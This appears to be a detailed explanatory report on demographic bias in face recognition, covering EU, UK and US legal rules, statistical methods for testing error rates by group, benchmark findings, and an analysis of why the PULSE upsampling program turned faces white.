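Articles 10 and 13 do not yet apply to any face system. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a package of changes in November 2025, and the part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The articles are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include most of the face systems discussed here, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU product-safety law. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow national preparations.

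Systems already on the market have more time to comply. A company that first sells a face matcher in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to private buyers without meeting Article 10, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

A European police force that signs a contract in early 2027 could therefore use software for more than three years before the Act requires it to be developed with representative data. The force can and should set an earlier deadline in the contract, because a false match can seriously harm a suspect.

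### Bridges and the British duty to check

Britain has no equivalent of Article 10. Its leading ruling on bias in face recognition rests on a general equality duty.

In 2017 and 2018 South Wales Police used live face recognition in Cardiff, scanning crowds and comparing the faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, who lived in the city, believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest, and he took the force to court. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, partly on privacy grounds and partly under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

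The court found that the force had never tried to establish, through its own tests or anyone else's, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept the details of its training data confidential. The judges thought this commercially understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force, because an authority cannot delegate the duty to its supplier.

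The force also argued that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software, and pointed out that people make identification mistakes too. The Home Office similarly says that officers will still decide when its age estimator is used. After Bridges, leaving the decision to officers can't replace a bias check.

One of the force's witnesses had reviewed the alerts and seen no sign of bias. But the system almost immediately deleted the faces that raised no alert, so the witness did not know how many people of each race or sex had passed the cameras. Without those totals, nobody could calculate a false alert rate for any group. A force that wants to comply therefore has to plan its test for bias before it switches the cameras on.

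The duty in section 149 of the Equality Act applies before an authority adopts a system and while the system is in use. It governs how authorities make decisions. An authority that finds a gap must consider it properly, but section 149 does not itself require a correction, though other parts of the Act forbid discrimination. The duty applies to public authorities and others who carry out public functions, so it does not cover an ordinary shop that scans its customers.

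### What the British government proposed in November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government answered a consultation on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises that any technology used by law enforcement will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. This would go further than Bridges, which let a force rely on its own checks.

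The government also plans an independent watchdog. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a police force that broke the rules from using the technology. A statutory code of practice would set standards for police, and a separate one would cover businesses, including shops, that use face recognition against crime. If the second code is enforceable, it could fill the gap that section 149 leaves.

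The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes these plans as high-level proposals. The proposed statute would cover law enforcement and other public bodies, and the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles. Until Parliament passes a law, Bridges and the existing patchwork of rules still apply.

The same announcement says that the Home Office has independently tested a new algorithm for searching stored images and found it "highly accurate and without bias". It gives no error rates by group. Those rates matter because British police have already searched the Police National Database with software that had a known bias. "Without bias" could mean that the testers found no difference between groups, or that they found one and thought it small enough. Readers can't tell which without group error rates and a stated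 limit on acceptable differences.

### Two American cases on testing and honest claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used its general powers against unfair and deceptive business practices in two face recognition cases, one involving a company that used a system and the other a company that sold one.

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the company had not tested the technology's accuracy before or after deployment, had not properly trained the staff who used it, and had no procedure for tracking how often matches were false or what employees did about them. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not enforced image quality standards, even though low-quality images made false alerts more likely.

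The complaint described thousands of false matches. According to SecurityInfoWatch, the system flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. It was also more likely to produce false matches in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. This comparison is between neighbourhoods, so it does not give an error rate for each group of customers, but routine monitoring could have picked up the pattern.

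Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition, according to *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (Zahn, 2023). The company disagreed with the allegations, according to Progressive Grocer, and no court ruled on them because it settled. The case still shows that a US operator can lose the use of a system for failing to test it, even without a statute on face recognition.

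IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim and for its claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the real number of people was about 100,000, and that NIST's test results undermined the company's claims.

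The FTC made its order against IntelliVision final on 13 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FTC issued final order in investigation into IntelliVision*. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker. It forbids IntelliVision to misrepresent how its software performs on people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and Quartz reports that any claim needs "competent and reliable" testing to support it.

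IntelliVision could comply without improving its software, either by testing it properly and describing the results accurately or by making no claims at all. The order therefore enforces honest disclosure but leaves it to the company and its buyers to correct any gap. Each order binds only the company it names, though other firms can read it as a warning.

### NIST's rules for proving identity online

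NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) apply when people prove who they are or log in to US government systems over a network, for example when a service compares a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence. They do not cover police searches for a suspect.

While NIST was drafting this version, Nextgov's *NIST's coming digital ID update includes standards for biometric proofing* (2022) reported that it would include performance requirements designed to prevent major discrepancies between demographic groups. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* later reported that the draft tightened the limit on false matches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

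A limit like this caps errors, but its effect on the gap between groups' error rates depends on how testers apply it. Suppose a tenth of the test comparisons are within group B and the rest are within group A. If the limit applies to the overall rate, and group A has no false matches, group B could have a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the system would still pass (0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001). If each group must meet the limit separately, group B is better protected, but its rate could still be 1 in 10,000 while group A's is 1 in a million, a hundredfold difference.

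An agency should therefore ask for results by group as well as the overall rate, and check them against the final volumes of the guidelines, since the 1 in 10,000 figure comes from reporting on a draft. The international standard *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO, 2024) explains how to estimate and report differences between groups, including their statistical uncertainty. Agencies can also look for outside certification. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has issued criteria for the new version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

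### Whether any rule fixes a permitted gap

Articles 10 and 13, the Bridges ruling, the British proposals and the two FTC cases give no figure for how far error rates may differ between groups. NIST's reported number is a limit on false matches, not on the difference between groups.

There are reasons for the law not to set a numerical limit on the gap between groups. An operator could meet such a limit by making the system worse for the group it serves best. The harm an error does also varies by use, so a single limit for all face systems would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

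A legal duty with no numerical limit is hard to enforce before someone gets hurt, and it lets an operator decide that a gap is acceptable after seeing how big it is. Regulators could avoid much of this by setting limits for particular uses. Until they do, the operator should write a maximum error rate for every group and a maximum difference between groups into the contract before testing starts.

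| Rule | Who is bound | Disclosure, testing or correction | Maximum permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems) | Providers of high-risk systems | Testing of data for bias, and correction through "appropriate measures" | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (same date) | Providers of high-risk systems | Disclosure to deployers, with group results "when appropriate" | None |
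| UK equality duty, as applied in Bridges (in force) | Public authorities and others carrying out public functions | Checks for bias before and during use; no automatic duty to correct | None; the court spoke of "unacceptable" bias |
| UK proposals of November 2026 (not yet law) | Police and other public bodies; a separate code for businesses | Independent testing of law enforcement technology; possible injunction against a force that breaks the rules | None announced |
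| FTC order against Rite Aid (2023) | Rite Aid | Five-year ban, after alleged failures to test and monitor | None |
| FTC order against IntelliVision (2025) | IntelliVision | Truthful claims, backed by testing | None |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 (final since July 2025) | Online identity services for US government systems | Minimum accuracy; NIST planned requirements to prevent major group differences | The reported limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to false matches, not to the gap |

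## Measuring how errors differ between groups

A contract that caps the error rate for every group is only useful if someone can check whether the system meets it. The way to check is disaggregated evaluation, which means testing a system and reporting the results for each group separately. It has five steps:

1. List the groups in the population of use and their intersections, such as women over 65 born in West Africa.
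2. Choose the error that causes the harm.
3. Set the match threshold to the value the operator will use.
4. Collect enough cases from each group.
5. Report each group's error rate with an interval showing how uncertain it is.

The contract already fixes the pass mark, and the tester should also settle the first three steps before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester can too easily pick the grouping or threshold that makes the system look best.

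### The errors and whom they hurt

A face matcher can go wrong in two ways when it compares two photographs. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that end in a false match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that end in a false non-match. (Programs that generate faces, such as PULSE, need other measures, which the next section covers.)

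For a search of a whole database, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) shows how the false positive identification rate (the share of searches for absent people that still return a match) depends on the false match rate. If the database has N entries and the algorithm compares the photograph with each of them independently, then

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

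The chance that a search falsely matches someone to a list of N people is close to N × the false match rate, as long as that product is small. In NIST's example, a casino keeps a list of 500 known cheats and uses a matcher with a false match rate of 1 in a million. Each innocent visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching someone on the list, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. The formula does not work for search algorithms that don't compare entries one by one, so those need a separate search test.

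Which error matters most depends partly on who passes the camera. At a stadium that scans for banned fans, almost no one is banned, and false positives fall on innocent people. At an aircraft gate, almost everyone is on the passenger list, and the usual error is a false non-match, which sends a passenger to the airline's staff. Police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking because of a false match. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026.

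Some police searches use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, and an investigator reviews them. If the person is not in the database, all eight are wrong, so this configuration alone makes the false positive identification rate 100% for every group. The tester therefore also has to measure how often investigators wrongly accept a candidate from each group.

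### Why one threshold gives groups different rates

Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and an average of 0.20 in group A and 0.25 in group B. A threshold of 0.55 is 3.5 standard deviations above A's average but only 3 above B's, so the false match rate is about 1 in 4,300 in group A and 1 in 740 in group B. Because false matches come only from the far end of each curve, they are nearly six times as common in group B even though the two curves mostly overlap. According to NIST, false match gaps arise from shifted score distributions like these.

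Raising the threshold to 0.65 cuts the rates to about 1 in 294,000 and 1 in 32,000. Both groups are much safer, but the ratio between their rates grows from about six to about nine. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the rates behind it. This also applies to the British police test figures discussed later.

Separate thresholds for each group would equalise the rates in theory, but a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. To do so, it would first have to classify the face by race or sex, and it would make errors in that too. NIST instead advises owners to set a single threshold that limits false positives in the worst-affected group. In the example, a threshold of 0.60 lowers group B's false positive rate to 1 in 4,300. It also causes more missed matches in both groups, so the tester should report both kinds of error at the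 chosen threshold.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 error-free trials in each group to show that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

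A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test would have needed about 4,700 trials. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, since adding trials until the system passes makes the bound too low.

A system that meets the limit can still fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A supplier who is confident in a system therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test that allows a few errors.

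Testing many groups raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose eight groups all have a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is then about 34%. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5% by the number of groups, which raises the requirement to about 5,100 error-free trials per group.

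Error rates take the most effort to measure for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of travellers, a random sample needs 150,000 travellers to include 3,000 of its members, so it is usually better to recruit them deliberately. Even NIST has had very uneven numbers of comparisons across groups. An annex to its 2019 study lists 1,954,864 same-person comparisons for Black men but only 10,995 for Asian women, so the missed-match rate for Asian women is much less certain.

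### Pairs that share a person

The formula assumes independent trials, and face comparisons are often not independent. A tester with five photographs each of 50 people can form 30,625 pairs of photographs that show different people. If none of them produced a false match, 3/n would suggest a rate below about 1 in 10,000. But the test covered only 50 people. Suppose one person in 100 has a face that the algorithm confuses with many others. A sample of 50 has a 60% chance of including no such person. If it does include one, that person appears in 1,225 of the pairs, and the false matches cluster in those pairs.

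Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested ways of calculating confidence intervals on simulated data. Even when two matchers had the same true accuracy, several common methods produced intervals that could lead a tester to conclude that one was worse. The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also has zero width when a test finds no errors. They recommend the Wilson interval, which works well near zero, with its variance adjusted for pairs that share a person. They add that these problems are particularly relevant to intersectional groups, for which testers often have few images.

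The simplest way to get independent trials is to use each person once. In each group, 3,000 different-person pairs then require 6,000 people, and 3,000 same-person pairs require 3,000 people with two photographs each. A search test requires 3,000 people per group who are not in the database, and its result holds only for that database. If an operator can't find that many people, it should report the wider interval and treat the limit as unproven.

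### Gender Shades and hidden intersections

The best-known early example of disaggregated evaluation is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested gender classification, in which software labels a face as male or female. This is a different task from recognising who someone is, and its error rates do not apply to face matching.

Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% of the faces in one existing benchmark and 86% in another were lighter-skinned. They built a new benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces into lighter and darker skin using dermatologists' six-point Fitzpatrick scale, then tested three commercial products on them.

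| Product | Everyone | All women | All darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

If a tester had reported results only by sex and by skin type separately, Microsoft's highest error rate for any group would have been 12.9%, but its error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%. Random guessing on this task has a 50% error rate, so an error rate of 34.7% is very poor.

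The sample was large enough to establish the gap between groups, but not to confirm that the best-served group's error rate was as low as it appeared. Microsoft's product made no errors on the roughly 385 faces of lighter-skinned men, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8%. For the roughly 270 darker-skinned women, its error rate has a 95% interval of about 16% to 26%, far above that. These results are for products sold in 2017 and don't show how current ones perform.

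### What NIST finds in current face recognition

NIST's current search test uses a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults. Algorithms search it with 858,098 better photographs, similar to those on visas. NIST reports results for eight groups: men and women born in eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia.

The gap between groups varies widely by algorithm. With one algorithm that NIST highlights, East Asian women had a false positive identification rate about 200 times that of eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database holds about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, which gives each search for an East Asian woman more chances of a false match. If the algorithm compares entries one by one, adjusting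 for this leaves a gap of roughly 60 times.

One-to-one comparison shows similar gaps when testers also group people by age. One algorithm was set to a threshold meant to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Its rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times as high. NIST still finds, as it did in its 2019 study, that leading algorithms generally produce more false positives for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and very young, though there are exceptions. Gaps in missed matches are much smaller. Some developers have addressed the gaps in their algorithms since 2019.

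The industry mainly replies that the error rates are tiny in absolute terms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a case in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and points out that 0.1% is still small. It adds that NIST tests any algorithm a company submits, and that weak ones are less likely to reach the market.

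This point is fair for unlocking a phone but much weaker for searches, because the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. Suppose an operator kept the same threshold, and so the same error rates, when searching a database of 1,000 people from the searched person's own group. By the formula above, a Black woman who is not in the database would have a 63% chance of a false match, and a white man about 10%. Operators normally raise the threshold for large databases, which lowers both figures but doesn't necessarily reduce the ratio between them, as the bell curves showed.

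One of the summary scores NIST calculates for each algorithm is the highest group error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so 1 means parity. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that in 2022 this score was almost always between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but ranged from about 6 to over 300 for false matches. The company Corsight announced at the time that its algorithm had equal false match rates for Black and white test groups, yet its false match score in the same round of tests was 20.63. Both can be true because the score also covers other groups, so a claim of equality applies only to the groups compared.

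Another score is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures the spread of error rates across all groups, and it can rank systems differently from the worst-group score. Suppose one system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 in seven groups and 4 in 10,000 in the eighth. A second has 1 in 10,000 in four groups and 6 in 10,000 in the other four. The first looks worse on the worst-group score (3.4 against 2.4) but better on the Gini coefficient (0.24 against 0.36). Neither score would change if every error rate were ten times as high. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research that also concluded that no single metric reliably measures demographic bias. A buyer should ask for the error rates for each group and use summary scores only to shorten a list of candidates.

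### The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark

Outside researchers can't download NIST's border photographs, and many public face datasets consist of pictures copied from the web without permission. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 datasets used to test fairness. The makers of seven well-known datasets had already withdrawn them.

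The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, a dataset published in Nature in November 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Everyone pictured signed a consent form written to meet EU privacy law, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. People can withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment, and the dataset's makers have promised to replace withdrawn images where possible. They also painted over bystanders who had not agreed to appear.

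The team collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on checking, legal work and a data platform. It rejected 5,855 images over problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person pictured. Higher pay for people who were hard to recruit may have encouraged some senders to fraudulently submit pictures of someone else.

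Three face matchers, ArcFace, CurricularFace and FaceNet, were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in hairstyles, which fits the earlier finding that hair hides more of women's faces. A developer could make the matcher less sensitive to changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women.

Across eight tasks, including face detection and matching, models tended to do best on younger people, lighter skin and Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, darker skin and African ancestry. But individual models could reverse the pattern. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on fairly light-skinned men of African ancestry. Another detector, MTCNN, did best on fairly light-skinned women of African ancestry and worst on men of European ancestry with mid-toned skin.

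The benchmark also covers general-purpose models that connect images and text. CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he/him" and 38% of those who use "she/her". When asked what crime a person had committed, BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

The dataset is better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out, because it is too small to certify a system for every group. It has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. A system that makes no errors on nine images could still have a true error rate of 28%. When the researchers compared the best- and worst-served groups, they included only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons.

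### How a careful test can still mislead

A test set with the same skew as the training set makes a model's average performance look better than it is, as happened with PULSE. It can also lead to a poorly chosen match threshold. NIST notes that buyers often use the threshold a supplier recommends, and that suppliers often base it on internal trials with a mix of people that may differ from the buyer's. If those trials included few older African women, a threshold that the supplier says gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 may produce a much higher rate among them.

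Guessed race labels can make the gap in error rates between groups look smaller or larger than it is. Many researchers have assigned race and gender by looking at the pictures. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have error rates of 2% and 12%, and a fifth of the labels in each group are wrong at random. The measured rates become 4% and 10%, so a gap of ten percentage points looks like one of six. The labeling mistakes may also not be random. If dim photographs make people look darker and also cause more matching errors, guessed labels can exaggerate a gap.

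Self-reported labels, as in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, avoid the need to guess people's demographics. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so it leaves out countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, including the UK and the US. Its categories therefore don't directly describe a Black Londoner. Skin tone can't replace ancestry, since Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups defined by both than between groups defined by only one.

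Finally, the test images may differ from those in use. Critics have faulted NIST for using images that are too good. NIST replies that large gaps in false positives appear even with good portraits. That supports its finding that the gaps exist, but it does not tell operators how large the gap is on their own cameras. Poor photographs cause missed matches, and they can also widen or narrow the gap in false positives, depending on the algorithm.

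Which group a model handles more accurately can depend on the test images. Software that finds people in images was more accurate for darker skin on the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark but for lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. How much of the body was visible significantly affected one detector's accuracy, and among images showing most of the body, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

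Controlled tests are useful for finding the causes of differences in errors between groups. In 2019, NIST ran searches on databases split equally between two groups to isolate one demographic factor at a time, and stated that these searches did not imitate any particular operation. NIST also advises testing the operational system itself. An operator can do this before launch by running searches offline in bulk, which gives thousands of searches for each group without anyone acting on a false match.

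## Finding the cause: the case of face upsampling

A test can show that a program makes more errors for one group without showing why. The remedy depends on the cause, because new training photographs help only if the fault lies in the old ones. If the fault lies in how the program uses the photographs, a developer can pay for a new dataset, retrain the program, and still have the same gap.

PULSE is a useful case because several teams have looked for the cause of its bias. Researchers can also separately change its two parts, a face generator trained on photographs and a search procedure that was not trained.

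### How PULSE produces a face

PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) can turn a picture of 16 × 16 pixels into one of 1,024 × 1,024, so each original pixel becomes 4,096 new ones. The input doesn't contain enough information to fill them, because a huge number of different sharp faces shrink to the same small picture. Older programs tried to minimise the average pixel error against the true photograph. An average of all the faces that fit does this best, so their results look blurred. PULSE instead looks for one realistic face that shrinks to the input.

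The realistic faces come from StyleGAN, a generator that Nvidia researchers trained on photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture of a face, and the set of all such lists is called its latent space. PULSE searches that space in five steps:

1. Pick a random point in the latent space.
2. Generate the face at that point.
3. Shrink the face to the size of the input and measure how far the two differ.
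4. Move the point slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeat 100 times.
5. Accept the face if the remaining difference is below a small limit.

The difference in step 3 is the downscaling loss. If S is the sharp candidate, B is the blurred input and DS is the operation that shrinks a picture, then

downscaling loss = ‖DS(S) − B‖ₚᵖ

The double bars mean that the program takes the difference at each pixel, raises its size to the power p and adds up the results. The formula does not compare the candidate with the person in the original photograph. A white man's face in dim light could shrink to the same pixels as a Black man's face in bright light, and the two faces would have an equally low loss.

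The faces PULSE invented were convincing. Forty raters scored pictures from 1 to 5, and PULSE's averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs and 2.92 for the best rival program. Viewers therefore have little reason to suspect that a face is wrong unless they know whose face it should be.

### Four suspected causes

In the section on bias that they later added to the paper, Menon and colleagues considered four explanations.

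One possible cause of the bias was the limit the team had placed on PULSE's search. The lists of numbers that StyleGAN turns into realistic faces lie close to the surface of a sphere, so PULSE searches only there. If the lists for faces of people of colour were away from that surface, PULSE would miss them. The team tried spheres of different sizes, but this seemed to make no difference.

Another possible cause was failure to converge. Perhaps few of StyleGAN's faces, when shrunk, match a pixelated picture of a person of colour, so the search often ends without a match. The first released code did not report these failures. The team counted how often PULSE found a match for each racial group and saw some variation, but did not think it was the main cause.

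The fault could also lie in the optimisation, the step-by-step search through the latent space. The space might contain suitable faces that the search doesn't reach. If so, starting the search from enough random points should find some of them. The team also tried this and saw no effect.

That left StyleGAN itself as the possible cause. The team observed that it produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, and cited a count by other researchers in which 72.6% of its faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. They concluded that any program built on StyleGAN would inherit this bias.

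StyleGAN's skew probably contributed, but the evidence in the paper is thin. The paper gives no figures for the tests with different spheres and starting points, so a reader can't tell how large an effect those tests could have missed. The team also did not retrain StyleGAN on other faces, which would have tested their conclusion directly. StyleGAN's training photographs may not explain all of its skew, either. The paper notes that generators of this type can fail to cover everything in their training data, which may make an existing skew worse.

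Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, suspected that the search caused the bias. According to The Verge, he used the same StyleGAN model on the same pixelated picture of Obama, started from different random places in the latent space, and got more non-white faces. This seems to contradict the team's test with random starting points, but the two searches may not have covered the same region. The team stayed within the part of the latent space that gives realistic faces, and it is unclear where Klingemann searched. Images from outside that part vary far more, and other researchers have even produced cats there.

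Klingemann's result suggests that StyleGAN could produce non-white faces that fit the picture, so the generator's range can't be the whole explanation. But the result comes from one photograph, and Klingemann himself said that nobody can judge an algorithm from a few samples.

### What the success rates measured

The team published figures for only one of their own bias tests, the count of matches. For this test they ran PULSE, without any retraining, on FairFace, a dataset with labels for seven racial groups. They took 100 pictures from each group, shrank them by a factor of 64 and ran PULSE five times on each picture.

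| Group | Runs in which PULSE found a matching face |
|---|---|
| Black | 79.2% |
| White | 83.4% |
| East Asian | 87.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 87.0% |
| Indian | 87.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 87.4% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 90.2% |

A run counted as a success if PULSE found any face that matched the input when shrunk, whatever that face's apparent race. A run that turned Obama into a white man would have counted as a success, so the test did not measure the fault people had complained about. White faces had the second-lowest success rate, although the program's outputs were mostly white.

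The differences are also uncertain. With 100 independent pictures, the 95% interval around 79.2% extends about eight points either way. The five runs per picture narrow it only somewhat, because runs on the same picture are not independent. The gap of 4.2 points between Black and white faces could easily be due to chance. The gap of 11 points between Black and Latino or Hispanic faces would be barely significant in an ordinary test on 100 pictures per group, but it is the largest of 21 possible comparisons and is not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

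The type of photograph may have mattered more than the demographic group. In the original tests on celebrity portraits, PULSE always found a match, but on FairFace it failed in about one run in six even for white faces. FairFace photographs vary more in camera angle and crop, and *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) later found that upsampling models trained on the standard portrait collections did not work well on FairFace.

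Menon and colleagues acknowledged that the samples were small and that the measure did not account for how varied the faces were. A more useful test would have counted how often the output kept the apparent race of the original.

### Changing the data and the search separately

A researcher can tell whether the photographs or the search is at fault by changing one and keeping the other. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) did this in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, using cats and dogs, whose labels are not in dispute. They trained StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator, on sets with different shares of cats. Then they shrank test pictures to as little as one pixel and restored them with two programs that used the same generator.

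One program was PULSE. The other, Posterior Sampling, picks at random among all the pictures that could have produced the blurred input, giving likelier pictures a higher chance. It moves step by step towards pictures that fit, as PULSE does, but adds random noise at each step so that it does not always favour the likeliest kind of picture. These are the results for inputs of 8 × 8 pixels:

| Training set | Program | Cats that became dogs | Dogs that became cats |
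|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | PULSE | 81% (101 of 125) | 2% (10 of 500) |
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | Posterior Sampling | 56% (70 of 125) | 12% (59 of 500) |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | PULSE | 32% (160 of 500) | 36% (179 of 500) |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | Posterior Sampling | 24% (119 of 500) | 29% (146 of 500) |

Training on balanced data nearly removed PULSE's gap. When cats made up 80% of the training set, the bias reversed, and PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats. This fits LeCun's remark about training the system on faces from Senegal.

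But the search method also matters. On the generator trained mostly on dogs, replacing PULSE with Posterior Sampling cut the error rate for cats from 81% to 56% without any new photographs. Balanced data also helped PULSE less when the input was only one pixel, and it still got 64% of cats and 37% of dogs wrong.

A program can exaggerate a skew in its data because the best single guess is usually a member of the majority. StyleGAN's faces are 72.6% white and 10.1% Black. If a Black face is five times as likely as a white one to produce a particular blurred picture, the odds are 5 × 10.1 = 50.5 for a Black face against 72.6 for a white one. A program that always chooses the likelier group will output a white face every time. Posterior Sampling would output a Black face in about 41% of runs, if these were the only two groups. PULSE does not calculate such odds, but its results for cats and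 dogs look much like those of a program that always chooses the majority.

The evidence for human faces is weaker. Jalal and colleagues gave the two programs different generators in that test, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the search. They also counted Posterior Sampling's errors by age and glasses, not by race.

### What fairness means for an invented face

Posterior Sampling made similar numbers of errors on cats and dogs, but a much higher share of the cats came out wrong. Whether that is fair depends on the definition. Let x be the original picture, y the blurred version, x̂ the program's output and Cᵢ the set of pictures showing group i. Jalal and colleagues proposed, among others:

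- Representation demographic parity (RDP): the program preserves each group equally often, so P(x̂ ∈ Cᵢ | x ∈ Cᵢ) is the same for every i.
- Proportional representation (PR): each group has the same share of the outputs as of the originals, so P(x̂ ∈ Cᵢ) = P(x ∈ Cᵢ).
- Conditional proportional representation (CPR): the shares also match among all the people whose pictures blur to the same y, so P(x̂ ∈ Cᵢ | y) = P(x ∈ Cᵢ | y) for every y.

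They proved that no program can satisfy both RDP and PR if one group is a majority and blurring sometimes makes it impossible to tell that group from the others. Suppose there are only two groups, 80% of people are in group A, and the program preserves each group 90% of the time. RDP holds, but A's share of the outputs is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, not 80%, so PR fails. With two groups, if the majority's share is m and the success rate for both groups is s, the majority's share of the outputs falls short by (1 − s)(2m − 1), which is above zero whenever m is more than half and s is less than 1.

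Whether a program satisfies RDP also depends on how people draw the groups. Suppose a program preserves 80% of East Asian faces and 80% of South Asian faces, and turns another 10% of each group into the other. It then keeps 90% of Asian faces Asian. To satisfy RDP, it would have to preserve 80% of white faces if the tester treats East Asians and South Asians as two groups, but 90% if the tester treats them as one.

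CPR avoids this problem because Posterior Sampling, and no other method, satisfies CPR for every possible grouping. With two groups, however, its error rate is higher for the smaller one. Jalal and colleagues also proved that weighting groups differently in the training distribution can make Posterior Sampling satisfy RDP for one chosen set of groups. When there are two groups, these weights are equal. This result gives some theoretical support for balancing the data, but only when Posterior Sampling is used and the group labels are known.

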